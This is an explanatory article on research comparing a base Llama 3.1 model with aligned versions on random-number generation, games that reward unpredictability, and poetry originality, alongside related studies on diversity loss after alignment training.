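# Base Models and Aligned Models Compared on Randomness and Creativity

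## What was compared, and why alignment might reduce variety

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, by Peter West and Christopher Potts, compares a raw language model with four assistants built from it to study what models lose when developers train them to act as assistants. When asked for a single random number, the raw model gave answers that were closer to evenly distributed. It also lost less heavily in games where predictability is a disadvantage, and wrote the poems that human judges found most original, though not the ones they found most pleasant. West and Potts, then at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia, published the paper at the Conference on Language Modeling (COLM) in Montréal in October 2025.

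A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next piece of text. An aligned model is a base model that developers have trained further to follow instructions and suit human preferences. In the abstract of a March 2025 talk at the University of Chicago, West described alignment as a family of techniques that aim to make models safer, more honest and better at following instructions. A model is called aligned because it has had this training, whether or not the training made it safe.

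### How a model turns probabilities into text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Software then picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Two runs on the same prompt can differ from the first token onward, and they tend to differ more when the model spreads its probability more widely across tokens.

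Pretraining pushes a base model to keep that spread. Suppose that in the training text a certain phrase continues with "tea" six times in ten and with "coffee" four times in ten. The model's expected error is lowest when it assigns a probability of 0.6 to "tea" and 0.4 to "coffee". If it assigned all the probability to "tea", its error would be very large each time "coffee" turned up. The model therefore learns the spread of human writing, which may be less even than the rolls of a fair die. For example, people who make up a "random" number favor certain numbers, and the training text reflects those preferences.

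Temperature is a setting that adjusts how evenly probability is spread across the possible tokens before one is drawn. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to one. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, temperature 1 leaves them unchanged, temperature 2 flattens them to about 0.42, 0.32 and 0.26, and temperature 0.5 sharpens them to about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. The ranking never changes. A high temperature raises the probability of every unlikely token in a vocabulary of many thousands, whether or not the token makes sense, and most of those tokens would ruin the sentence.

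### What each training stage changes

The usual sequence of training steps after pretraining comes from OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, a set of assistants built from its GPT-3 model. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They hired 40 contractors to write example answers to prompts, then trained GPT-3 on the answers, using about 13,000 prompts. SFT measures error the same way as pretraining and changes only the training text. If the example answers resemble one another more than web text does, the predictions that minimize error are also less varied.

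Reinforcement learning (RL) changes the goal. The contractors ranked several answers to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learned to predict their rankings. The assistant then produced answers of its own, and training raised the probability of those that the reward model scored highly. Engineers call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, trained their models on a standard form of the reward, which in simplified notation is

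R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer and r is the reward model's score. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the new model π differs from the SFT model π₀, and β sets how strongly that difference is penalized. The model that maximizes this quantity gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β).

That formula can narrow a distribution sharply. If the SFT model gives two jokes equal probability and the reward model scores one of them 0.1 higher, then at β = 0.05, the value Kirk and colleagues used, the better joke ends up with about 88 percent of the pair's combined probability. With a gap of 0.3, it ends up with more than 99 percent. Real training doesn't fully reach this ideal, but it moves the model in that direction. No term in the formula rewards variety. The reward model scores one answer at a time, so repeating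 a joke doesn't lower its score. Only the KL penalty helps preserve variety, and it can preserve only as much as the SFT model had.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) optimizes the same objective without a separate reward model. For each pair of preferred and rejected answers, it measures how much the probability of each has changed since the start of training, then widens the gap between these changes in favor of the preferred answer. Other valid answers, which appear in no pair, are not guaranteed to keep their probability.

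Much of this narrowing is deliberate. If the evidence makes a claim 80 percent likely, a model that always answers "probably" serves users better than one that answers "yes" in four conversations out of five and "no" in the fifth. Companies also accept the loss of variety because people can strongly prefer an aligned model's answers. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger. The narrowing becomes a problem when a request has no single best answer.

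### Mode collapse, diversity loss and alignment tax

Writers on the subject use these terms almost interchangeably, but they refer to different things and call for different measurements.

Mode collapse is the concentration of a model's outputs on one or a few answers where many would be valid. It is a property of a probability distribution, so a researcher who can see the model's probabilities may be able to detect it before the model writes anything. The LessWrong post *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* defines it in measurable terms as a large rise in the model's confidence together with a fall in entropy, the standard measure of how unpredictable a draw is.

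Diversity loss is a drop in how much a model's answers to the same prompt differ. Kirk and colleagues measured diversity by drawing 16 answers to each of 500 prompts and checking how many distinct word sequences the answers contained, how close they were in meaning, and how often they contradicted rather than implied one another. A model can score well on one measure and badly on another. For example, it may spread its probability over dozens of wordings that all make the same point, so its token predictions are diverse but its finished answers are near-duplicates. *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* therefore treats the diversity of token predictions separately from the diversity of finished outputs, and reports that SFT and reward-based training affect them differently.

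An alignment tax is any ability that a model loses through alignment training, so showing one requires a scored task. Loss of variety counts as a tax only where the task needs variety, which naming the capital of France does not. West and Potts chose tasks on which predictable answers score lower, so they can claim that aligned models lost ability, not only that their output distributions changed.

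People commonly use "mode collapse" more loosely. *Generative AI mode collapse*, a page on essayist Gwern Branwen's website, applies the term to any loss of creativity or diversity after post-training.

### Evidence before 2025

In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues used the phrase "alignment tax" for a drop in their models' scores on public tests. After RLHF, the models scored below GPT-3 on several of these tests, including reading comprehension, everyday reasoning and translation from French. Mixing some ordinary pretraining into the RL stage removed most of the loss, and the contractors rating the answers liked them no less. The loss was unrelated to creativity, and none of the tests named in that account required a varied set of answers.

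Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a LessWrong post by a researcher writing as janus, brought the question of variety to a wider audience on 8 November 2022. The post compared OpenAI's base model davinci with text-davinci-002, a version tuned to follow instructions. When asked "are bugs real?", the tuned model returned nearly the same noncommittal paragraph on every run, often with a probability above 99 percent for each successive token. For a random integer up to 100, davinci's probabilities were fairly even, with 42 slightly more likely, while text-davinci-002 gave a single number a probability of roughly 10 to 70 percent, depending on the prompt.

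Janus also tried raising the temperature. A temperature of 1.4 made little difference, and at 1.9 the text soon became incoherent without first becoming varied in a sensible way. When janus edited a sentence partway through an answer and let the model continue, the text often returned to the same ending. *Mysteries of mode collapse* therefore treats the effect as more than a lowered temperature. This is persuasive for the prompts janus tried, but there were only a handful, picked because they looked strange, and on other prompts the tuned model's answers varied much as the base model's did.

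The post originally blamed RLHF in both its title and text. Janus later added a correction saying that, according to several credible sources, OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. A reader commenting on *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* pointed to OpenAI's description of the method, which was supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on human demonstrations and on model outputs that raters had given 7 out of 7. This made SFT a more likely cause but didn't rule out RL. According to another commenter, Jan Leike of OpenAI had said that the top-rated outputs came from a mix of previously trained models. If some of those had been trained with RL, fine-tuning on their outputs could have reproduced its effects. The follow-up post on RLHF and mode collapse found more mode collapse in text-davinci-002 than in OpenAI's RLHF model. It also found some cases in which RLHF models had higher entropy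 than base models.

Kirk and colleagues used controls that the forum posts lacked. They trained Meta's first LLaMA model, at 7 billion parameters, to summarize Reddit posts, and measured variety after SFT and again after RL. Summaries of the same post became much less varied after RL in both wording and meaning. The count of contradictions and implications did not differ meaningfully, and neither did early tests on general instruction following, perhaps because the measures suit short texts. Variety fell further when they raised β, although the formula above suggests that a higher β should hold the model closer to its SFT starting point and so preserve variety. Because their baseline was the SFT model and not the base model, the study shows what RL adds to the narrowing but not what SFT had already done.

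At about the same time, *Predicting vs. Acting* (2024), by Li, Shi and colleagues including West, reported that RLHF models also get worse at predicting the next token of arbitrary documents, the task their base models were trained on. West and Potts open their own paper with a complaint from the editors of *I Am Code*, a 2023 book of AI poetry, that model-written poems got worse as newer, more aligned models came out. This is weak evidence that alignment was the cause, because successive commercial models also differ in size, data and much else, and the editors could not vary the alignment training alone.

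### One base model, four aligned versions

West and Potts could compare base and aligned models because by 2025 outsiders could download a strong base model and several aligned versions of it. They used Meta's Llama 3.1, at 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Three of the aligned versions come from Tulu 3, an openly documented training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, and the fourth is Meta's own.

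| Version | Training after the base model |
|---|---|
| Tulu-SFT | SFT |
| Tulu-DPO | SFT, then DPO |
| Tulu-Full | SFT, then DPO, then RL |
| Llama-Instruct | SFT, DPO and rejection sampling |

Rejection sampling means generating several answers and keeping only the best-scoring ones for further training. The number and game experiments cover all five models at both sizes. Human judges compared poems from only the base model, Tulu-Full and Llama-Instruct, all at 70 billion parameters.

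Within each size, all five models share the same architecture, vocabulary and pretraining data. A difference between the base model and Llama-Instruct must therefore come from what happened after pretraining or from how the experimenters prompted the models. The design does not separate the effect of a training method from the effect of its data. Tulu-SFT and Llama-Instruct, for example, differ in both. Comparisons between sizes are also harder to interpret because West and Potts ran the larger models at reduced numerical precision to fit them on their hardware.

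The wording of the prompts is a harder problem. Each aligned model received its instruction in the conversation format it had trained on, and Llama-Instruct also received a line describing it as an expert at following human instructions. The base model received plain text, sometimes reworded, because a base model continues a passage more readily than it follows an instruction. Some difference of this kind is unavoidable, and identical wording would have put the base model at a disadvantage, but framing can greatly affect the results. In 2022, Janus found that text-davinci-002 gave fairly evenly distributed random numbers when the prompt imitated a Python session, and much less evenly distributed ones when the same code appeared inside a chat. Part of the measured gap may therefore come from the chat format rather than a lasting change in what the model can do.

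The comparison covers only one model family, so the result may not apply to others. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) also cautions that recent base models such as Llama may have trained on text written by other language models, which nobody outside the companies can rule out. If Llama 3.1 trained on text written by AI assistants, its base version would resemble its aligned versions more than an older base model would, and the comparison would probably understate the effect of alignment. A follow-up by Samanta, Holtzman and West, *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (2026), adds a second family, OLMo 2, and uses saved checkpoints to examine where in training the narrowing arises.

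West and Potts conclude that popular alignment recipes erode abilities that base models already have, and that developers should not apply these recipes to every use. They also observe that models with higher scores on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking based on standard tests, tend to do worse on tasks that need unpredictability. They suggest that this may reflect a fundamental trade-off, but leave the question open. The correlation can't settle it, because it rests on ten related models and because alignment training could raise leaderboard scores and lower randomness scores without either change requiring the other.

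West and Potts say in their ethics statement that they support deploying only safe systems, and they do not ask companies to release large, untested base models to the public. They also allow that a model's weakness at unpredictable strategies could be good for safety. Agents that bargain on a user's behalf may need such strategies, but the strategies are mostly useful in competitive and sometimes deceptive settings.

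## Random numbers and games of unpredictability

A single random number can't be judged right or wrong, but a thousand of them can be compared with what a fair source would produce. Simple games in which predictable players do worse offer a similar standard, because game theory gives the best strategy and its average score. Researchers can therefore measure how far a model falls short on these tasks without human judges.

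### One number from 0 to 10

West and Potts asked each model for a random integer from 0 to 10 and repeated the request until they had 1,500 usable answers. A fair source would give each of the eleven integers about 136 times. They measured the distance from that ideal with Pearson's chi-squared statistic, which in its usual form is

χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

Here O is the number of times an integer came up, E is the number of times a fair source would produce it on average, and the sum runs over all eleven integers. Perfectly even counts score zero, but a fair source scores about 10 because of chance variation. A model that answered 7 half the time and spread its other answers evenly would score about 3,000.

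The base models scored clearly worse than Python's random number generator, and the aligned models scored roughly ten or more times worse than the base models. The number 7 accounts for much of the gap. Llama-Instruct, whose answers were the least even, gave 7 most of the time, while Tulu-SFT's answers were the most even of the four aligned versions. The preference predates alignment, since 7 was also the base models' most common answer, though by a much smaller margin. People favor 7 too, so the base models may have learned this preference from human writing, and alignment training may then have strengthened it.

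All five 70B models, including the base model, were further from an even distribution than their 8B counterparts, although performance usually improves with size. The larger models' reduced numerical precision may be part of the reason.

Two other model families show a similar gap between base and aligned versions. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) asked models for a random digit from 0 to 9 and read the probabilities of each digit instead of collecting answers. They switched off the step-by-step reasoning that newer models write before answering, so the first token was the answer. OLMo3-7B-Think gave the digit 3 a probability of 69 percent. Qwen3-8B gave one digit 66 percent and another 31 percent, leaving less than 3 percent for the other eight. In the corresponding base models, every digit had between about 5 and 14 percent, against an ideal of 10.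 The test covers only two small models and one kind of request, and a base model's answers can depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. Still, the results make it unlikely that West and Potts's finding is peculiar to Llama 3.1, and they show that the favorite number is not always 7.

### Why a higher temperature does not close the gap

West and Potts tested whether alignment had only sharpened the base model's distribution, in which case a higher temperature would reverse the effect. They ran each aligned 8B model at temperatures of 1.0, 1.5, 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0, and picked the lowest setting at which its next-token entropy was at least as high as the base model's. All four aligned models still gave less even numbers than the base model.

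The extra entropy from the higher temperature had gone to the wrong tokens. Suppose a model gives 7 a probability of 0.8, gives each of the other ten integers 0.019, and divides the remaining 0.01 among 10,000 irrelevant tokens. Raising the temperature to 3 makes 7 only about 3.5 times as likely as each other integer, down from about 42 times. But the irrelevant tokens now hold about 96 percent of the total probability. Even among the usable answers, 7 still comes up about 26 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for a fair source.

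Gu and colleagues raised the temperature as high as 10. The answers still failed a statistical test for fairness, and the models increasingly failed to give a number in the required format.

Models that reason before answering have a further problem. Gu and colleagues point out that the reasoning may already have determined the answer by the time the model writes it down, so the final random draw has little effect. In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) told Gemini 2.5 Pro to answer "1" with a stated probability and "0" otherwise. With the probability set at 45 percent, it answered "1" in 2 of 100 separate calls. Raising the temperature to 2, the highest setting Google allowed, made essentially no difference. Seven other models behaved similarly, almost never answering "1" when its stated probability was below one half and almost always doing so when it was above.

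### Sequences that avoid repeats

A model that can see its earlier answers may be able to correct its bias, so West and Potts also asked for ten random integers from 0 to 10 in a single response. Every model's overall frequencies became more even. At 8B, the base model's were still the most even, with a chi-squared score of 13.9 against 52.3 to 129.1 for the aligned models. At 70B, however, three of the four aligned models had more even frequencies than the base model, which scored 29.2. Tulu-Full scored 18.3, Tulu-SFT 21.8 and Tulu-DPO 22.9, while Llama-Instruct scored 43.6.

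Even frequencies are easy to produce without any randomness. A list of ten integers with no repeats has to include all but one of the eleven available, so a model that never repeats itself will use most of them about equally often, whatever order it puts them in. Truly random lists rarely look like this. The first number can be anything, the second has a 10 in 11 chance of differing from it, the third has a 9 in 11 chance of differing from both, and so on. The probability of ten different integers is

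(11 × 10 × 9 × … × 2) / 11¹⁰ = 11! / 11¹⁰ ≈ 0.0015

or about one list in 650. The average number of repeats follows from a similar calculation. A given integer is missing from a random list with probability (10/11)¹⁰, or about 0.386. A list therefore contains about 11 × 0.614 ≈ 6.8 different integers on average, and the other 3.2 entries are repeats.

West and Potts found that lists from Python's generator and from both base models most often contained three repeats, while lists from every aligned model most often contained none. Tulu-SFT came closest to the random pattern among the aligned models, but it was still further away than the base model. Llama-Instruct, Tulu-DPO and Tulu-Full also tended to put particular integers at particular positions in the list, which the base models and Tulu-SFT did much less. Someone who knew that a model avoided repeats could rule out each integer once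 it had appeared, and after nine different integers only two candidates would remain.

Later models correct themselves in a similar way. Yang and Zhang found that when they asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for two answers in one response, with a 49 percent probability of "1", it nearly always gave "0" first and "1" second. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) had models choose repeatedly between two letters with equal probability while showing them their previous choices. Google's Gemma 4 chose each letter exactly five times in all 48 of its ten-choice sequences. A fair coin would split evenly in about 12 of 48. Balancing the totals this way makes the next choice easier to guess as the sequence goes on.

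Models do little better when they write longer lists. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) asked 11 models to draw 1,000 values from each of 15 standard distributions, such as the bell curve. When a model wrote all the values in one response, the best model passed a statistical test on six of the 15 distributions, and the median model passed on one. When each value came from a separate request, 10 of the 11 models failed on all 15.

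### Playing against an opponent that knows the odds

A program can get random numbers from a standard library, so a model's weakness at producing them may not matter much in itself. It matters more when unpredictability is part of a larger decision. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock loses to anyone who notices and plays paper. The safe approach is a mixed strategy, which picks among moves with set probabilities so that an opponent cannot predict the next one. In this game, that means playing each move with probability one third. If both players do this, neither can gain by changing strategy, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium.

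West and Potts tested their models at rock-paper-scissors against a computer opponent that had access to the model's probabilities for its next move, but not to the move itself. The opponent played whatever beats the most likely move. Suppose a model plays rock with probability 0.5 and paper and scissors with probability 0.25 each. The opponent plays paper, so the model loses half the time, ties a quarter of the time and wins a quarter of the time. Its expected net score is 25 − 50 = −25 points per hundred rounds.

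This opponent is strong but not perfect. Against a model that plays rock 45 percent of the time, scissors 40 percent and paper 15 percent, it would choose paper, winning 45 percent of rounds and losing 40. Rock would be better, winning 40 percent and losing 15. The measured losses may therefore understate how much the model could lose to a better opponent.

Each model played 500 games of ten rounds, with the results of earlier rounds in its prompt. In a second game, hide-and-seek, the model picked one of seven hiding places and the opponent searched the place the model was most likely to choose. The table gives net scores, the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost. A model that chose each hiding place with equal probability would escape six times in seven, for a net score of 71.4.

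| Model | Rock-paper-scissors, 8B | Rock-paper-scissors, 70B | Hide-and-seek, 8B | Hide-and-seek, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal player | 0 | 0 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Base | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Tulu-SFT | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| Tulu-DPO | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| Tulu-Full | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |
| Llama-Instruct | −36.9 | −50.1 | −13.0 | −38.0 |

The base model came first in all four columns, but at both sizes it lost more rounds of rock-paper-scissors than it won, where an ideal player would have broken even. Its lead over Tulu-SFT in that game is also small. With 5,000 rounds per model, chance alone would typically shift a net score by about one point, so the 3.8-point gap at 8B is weak evidence by itself. The hide-and-seek gaps are far too large for chance to explain. At 70B, the opponent found the base model in about a quarter of rounds and Tulu-Full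 in two thirds. Size has no consistent effect. The 70B base model did better than the 8B version in both games, while the larger Llama-Instruct did worse in both.

To see where the aligned models went wrong, West and Potts tracked the probability of each model's most likely move in rock-paper-scissors. This probability is one third for a perfectly unpredictable player and 1 for a completely predictable one. The base models tended to stay near 0.5, while the 70B Llama-Instruct came close to 1 in some rounds. Every aligned model became more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss, much as people grow more confident when things go well. The base models were about equally predictable after a win or a loss, and slightly less predictable after a tie.

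Weak strategic play may make models safer, as West and Potts suggest, but a defender may also need to be unpredictable. Gu and colleagues had three Gemini models act as security agents choosing which of four servers to inspect. The prompt told the models to select each server with equal probability so that an attacker could not exploit them. If they had done so, an attacker would have succeeded 75 percent of the time, since each server would go uninspected in three cases out of four. Over 1,024 separate calls, Gemini 3.1 Pro inspected one server about 70 percent of the time and another about 30 percent, and almost never checked the other two. An attacker who had learned each model's pattern and targeted its least inspected server would have succeeded 97 to 99.9 percent of the time. The test included no base models, so it does not show how much of this predictability comes from alignment.

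### Supplying the randomness from outside

If models have difficulty generating randomness, a developer can supply it. Gu and colleagues gave Qwen3 models a random number between 0 and 1 in the prompt and asked them to use it to pick a digit. The models divided the range into ten equal parts and chose the digit whose part contained the number. Versions with 4 billion parameters or more passed the statistical test that models had failed without this help.

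Letting a model run code does not reliably give it random numbers. Gemini models wrote programs that called Python's random number generator but usually did not set a seed, the starting value from which the generator calculates its output. The test environment appears to have used the same seed each time it started, so separate calls kept returning the same number. Telling the models to set the seed from the current time fixed this for Gemini 3.0 Pro, but Gemini 2.5 did not always follow the instruction. Gu and colleagues suggest giving models a random-number tool that keeps its state from one call to the next.

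Foster tested a simple tool of this kind on six current models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. None was a base model, so the study shows that the failure persists in current models but doesn't show that alignment causes it. The same limit applies to the tests by Yang and Zhang and by Zhao and colleagues.

In Foster's first task, the prompt told the model to choose one letter with a stated probability and another letter otherwise. The nine stated probabilities ran from 1 to 99 percent. With reasoning on and without the tool, the models missed the stated probabilities by an average of 15.5 to 18.7 percentage points. A model that always chose the likelier letter, and split evenly when the two were equally likely, would miss by 15.4 points. Four of the six models always chose the likelier letter when the probabilities were unequal. Reasoning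 before answering raised the average error of Alibaba's Qwen3.8 from 9.1 points to 18.4.

The tool returned a new number between 0 and 1 each time a model called it. With it, average errors fell to between 0.9 and 3.0 points. Chance variation would give even a perfect player an error of about 1.3 to 2.5 points at these sample sizes, so the tool nearly solved the problem of following stated probabilities.

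The tool did not solve the problem of choosing the right probabilities. Foster's second task was a version of matching pennies. Two players, Row and Column, each choose one of two options at the same time. Row earns more when the choices match, and Column earns more when they differ. Foster then raised Row's prize for matching on the first option to 2, 4 or 8 times the base prize. Row's best protection is still to choose each option half the time, because Column can profit from any preference for the first option by choosing the second. Column should choose the first option less often as the prize grows, with a probability of one half, one quarter or one eighth. When the models played Row without the tool and the prize was at its highest, they chose the first option 95 to 99.7 percent of the time. In an earlier experiment with people, 96 percent had done the same.

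Four of the six models remained exploitable even with the random-number tool available. Foster worked out an opponent's best reply from half of each model's choices and tested it on the other half. Against those four models, the opponent earned about 4 to 14 percent more than it would have against ideal play. Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna showed no measurable loss. Some of the others did not use the tool when they needed it. Gemma 4 asked for a random number in 98 percent of decisions when the prize was lowest, but in only 7 percent at the two higher prize levels. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning asked for one in 94 percent of decisions at those higher levels but still got the probabilities wrong. As the column player, it chose the first option 33 and 31 percent of the time, instead of the correct 25 and 12.5 percent.

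## Judging originality, quality and variety in writing

A poem has no correct distribution or best possible score, so researchers who study creative writing rely on the judgment of people or other language models. The results also depend on what the judges are asked. Readers can say which of two poems is more original or which they like better, but they cannot tell from one poem whether the model would write much the same thing next time.

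### The poetry contest

West and Potts had GPT-4 list ten everyday topics, then asked each model for four-line poems on them. The human evaluation covered four topics (coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones). For each topic, they drew five poems at random from each of three 70B models: the base model, Llama-Instruct and Tulu-Full. Workers on Prolific, a site that recruits paid participants, compared two poems at a time. They judged originality, pleasantness and overall preference in separate tasks, so that one judgment would not influence another. The four topics and three criteria made 12 contests of 15 poems, each with 60 comparisons, for a total of 720.

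West and Potts turned the comparisons into rankings with a variant of the Bradley–Terry model. In its standard form, the model gives each poem a strength s and assumes that poem i beats poem j with probability

s_i / (s_i + s_j)

A poem twice as strong as another should win two comparisons in three. The software finds the strengths that best fit the workers' choices, and the strongest poem wins the contest. This method can rank two poems that no worker compared directly, which is useful because 15 poems form 105 possible pairs.

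| Model | Originality wins | Pleasantness wins | Preference wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Llama-Instruct | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Tulu-Full | 0 | 2 | 2 |

West and Potts also measured how closely the rankings agreed, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Averaged over the four topics, preference had a correlation of 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality.

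The coffee poems show the difference in style. The base model's poem, which won for originality, opens with "Adenosine wrapped in caffeine" and describes neurotransmitters that "go insane". An aligned model won for pleasantness with a poem that opens with "Rich aroma fills the air" and calls coffee "a soothing friend". However, the base model sometimes used stock phrases, describing coffee in another poem as "Creamy, rich and bold".

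### How strong the evidence is

Each poem appeared in only about eight comparisons per contest, so the winner of any one contest is uncertain. A poem that readers favor 60 percent of the time would still win four or fewer of its eight comparisons about 41 percent of the time.

The originality result is stronger than the pleasantness result because it held for all four topics. If every poem were equally likely to win, a given model would win all four contests with probability (1/3)⁴, or about 1.2 percent, but would win none of them about 20 percent of the time. One preference win out of four is also close to what each model would get by chance. The preference rankings are more informative, and the base model's poems had a median rank of 10.5 out of 15, the worst of the three models.

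With 15 poems, chance typically moves a rank correlation by about 0.27 in either direction, and an average over four topics by about 0.13. The link between preference and pleasantness is therefore probably real, while the −0.08 correlation between preference and originality is indistinguishable from zero. The workers' preferences had little to do with originality, which matters because developers often train models on preferences of this kind.

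West and Potts compared the models' best poems because people usually judge art by the best work. A poetry prize goes to one poem, and a writer using a model can keep the best of 20 drafts. This choice favors a model whose poems vary more in quality. If two models' poems are equally original on average and their originality follows a bell curve, the best of five poems from each will typically be about 1.2 standard deviations above the average, so the model with the wider spread will tend to win. The comparison therefore does not show that a typical base-model poem is more original than a typical aligned-model poem.

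It also leaves out much of what makes writing creative. Four lines give a model little room to develop an idea or sustain a voice, and workers comparing poems quickly cannot tell whether one is worth rereading. They also cannot easily tell whether a phrase is new or only unfamiliar to them. For example, the base model's winning poem about sleep includes the phrase "thy receding power", which stands out beside modern verse but would have been conventional two centuries ago.

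### Original texts and varied texts

Originality depends on how a text compares with what readers already know, while variety depends on how the texts in a set compare with one another. A model that always returned the same inventive poem would be original but not varied. Another model could produce a thousand different poems and still lack originality if they were all clichés.

The poetry contest measured originality, but the poems also differed in variety. One aligned model opened three of its five coffee poems with the same line about rich aroma and the other two with another line about a steaming cup. All five of Llama-Instruct's sleep poems began with the word "Softly". This repetition may have affected the originality scores, because a worker who judged several pairs could have seen the same opening more than once.

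In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024) studied variety from the standpoint of psychology. Some researchers have proposed using language models in place of human participants, which would require the models to reproduce the differences in how people understand concepts. Murthy, Ullman and Hu used models to simulate populations of individuals, then compared the differences between individuals with the variation in each individual's own answers, which helps separate diversity from noise. For example, if two simulated people associate the word "justice" with different colors, but each also picks a new color every time, their disagreement is little evidence of how they think.

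No model was as diverse as the human population, and aligned models were generally less diverse than versions that had only been instruction fine-tuned. This suggests that the loss of variety affects concepts as well as wording. But the comparison started from fine-tuned models, so it does not measure the full difference between base and aligned models.

### Does the lost variety matter?

Some of a base model's variety is worthless because it comes from failures to answer the question. The model may respond with an unrelated list, a fragment of computer code or another question, which makes its responses differ more from one another. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) argues that aligned models lose mostly this kind of variety and combine much of the rest into single, longer answers.

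Researchers compared the 7-billion-parameter base and chat versions of Llama 2 on 434 questions about disputed topics and 50 other open-ended questions, such as who the greatest woman in history is. They sampled five answers to each question and measured the share of words that pairs of answers had in common. On the disputed questions, this overlap rose from 0.17 for the base model to 0.36 for the chat model. Average answer length rose from 37 words to 412, and helpfulness, as rated by GPT-4, rose from 2.21 to 4.78 out of 5.

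Lake and colleagues then tested whether the chat model had lost useful content. They checked how much of each base-model answer the chat model's answer covered, and had GPT-4 rate the base-model answer for helpfulness. The base-model answers with a lot of content missing from the chat model's answer tended to be unhelpful, while the chat model usually covered the content of the helpful ones. On the disputed questions, the base model mostly answered either yes or no. The chat model more often presented both sides, so its answers resembled one another even though each contained more points of view. Lake and colleagues describe this as a shift from distributional pluralism, in which different answers express different views, to Overton pluralism, in which one answer covers the range of reasonable views.

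Lake and colleagues also found that the base model could imitate the chat model without further training when they gave it example answers and a summary of the answer they wanted. On the 50 open-ended questions, the closest of its five attempts had an average word overlap of 0.33 with the chat model's answer, almost the same as the 0.34 between two of the chat model's answers. On this evidence, alignment mainly made one existing kind of answer more likely.

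This is a good explanation for factual and advisory questions, but it does not apply well to the tasks West and Potts chose. A model can combine five arguments in one answer, but it cannot combine five poems into one poem or five moves into one round of rock-paper-scissors. Lake and colleagues also excluded writing tasks from their open-ended questions, tested no model larger than 7 billion parameters, and relied on GPT-4 for most of their judgments.

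Even on tasks with right and wrong answers, producing fewer wrong answers explains only part of the variety lost in post-training. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared base and post-trained versions of Olmo 3, an open model family, and measured variety again after discarding incorrect answers. About 83 percent of the loss remained on a test of following checkable instructions, 57 to 64 percent on mathematics, and less than 10 percent on one programming test.

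### Counting only good variety

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, build quality into the measure of diversity itself. This makes their study a direct challenge to West and Potts, especially since they tested the same Llama 3.1 and Tulu 3 families, along with the older Llama 2 and Tulu 2. For creative writing, they scored each pair of texts as

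diversity = V₁ × V₂ × (1 − similarity)

Here V₁ and V₂ are the quality of the two texts, and all three inputs run from 0 to 1. Two good stories, each with quality 0.9, and similarity 0.7 score about 0.24. Two weak stories, each with quality 0.4, and similarity 0.2 score about 0.13, although they differ far more.

Shypula and colleagues used 100 story prompts and had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini judge both quality and similarity. Without accounting for quality, they found that models trained on preferences, through DPO or RL, were less diverse than base models by 4.58 standard deviations, where researchers usually call 0.8 large. When the measure included quality, the preference-tuned models scored higher than base models by 1.53 standard deviations and higher than SFT models by 1.54.

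The reversal depends on how heavily the formula weights quality. Because the formula multiplies the two quality scores, doubling the quality of every story quadruples the diversity score. Another equally reasonable formula could give the aligned models a smaller lead or none. The same model also made both judgments, so any bias it has toward polished assistant prose would raise the aligned models' scores.

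Shypula and colleagues avoided this problem in a second experiment by using computer programs. They gave the models 108 open-ended programming tasks and counted a program as valid if it ran without errors on every test input. Two programs counted as the same if they produced identical outputs. Preference-tuned models again had higher quality-adjusted diversity than the SFT models, because many more of their programs were valid. Among valid programs alone, however, they produced more duplicates.

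The right measure therefore depends on what happens to the bad outputs. A company that sends every output to a customer needs each one to be good, so quality-adjusted diversity suits it. A poet who reads 20 drafts and keeps one can tolerate 19 failures, and may get more from a model whose best drafts are unlike the others.

### Better stories that resemble one another

Karouzos and colleagues found both effects at once in story writing. They drew 16 stories for each of 500 prompts from 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3 and had GPT-4.1 mini compare the post-trained models' stories with the base model's. It chose the post-trained story in 97.3 percent of comparisons, whether the post-trained model reasoned before answering or answered directly.

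Variety in meaning fell by about 63 percent, from 0.54 for the base model to 0.20 for both post-trained versions. Karouzos and colleagues measured it by converting each story into a list of numbers that represents its content and averaging the distance between stories written for the same prompt. By a related measure, 16 stories contained the equivalent of 6.9 distinct ones for the base model and 2.6 for the post-trained versions. But variety in wording rose from 0.23 to about 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the post-trained models were telling similar stories in different words.

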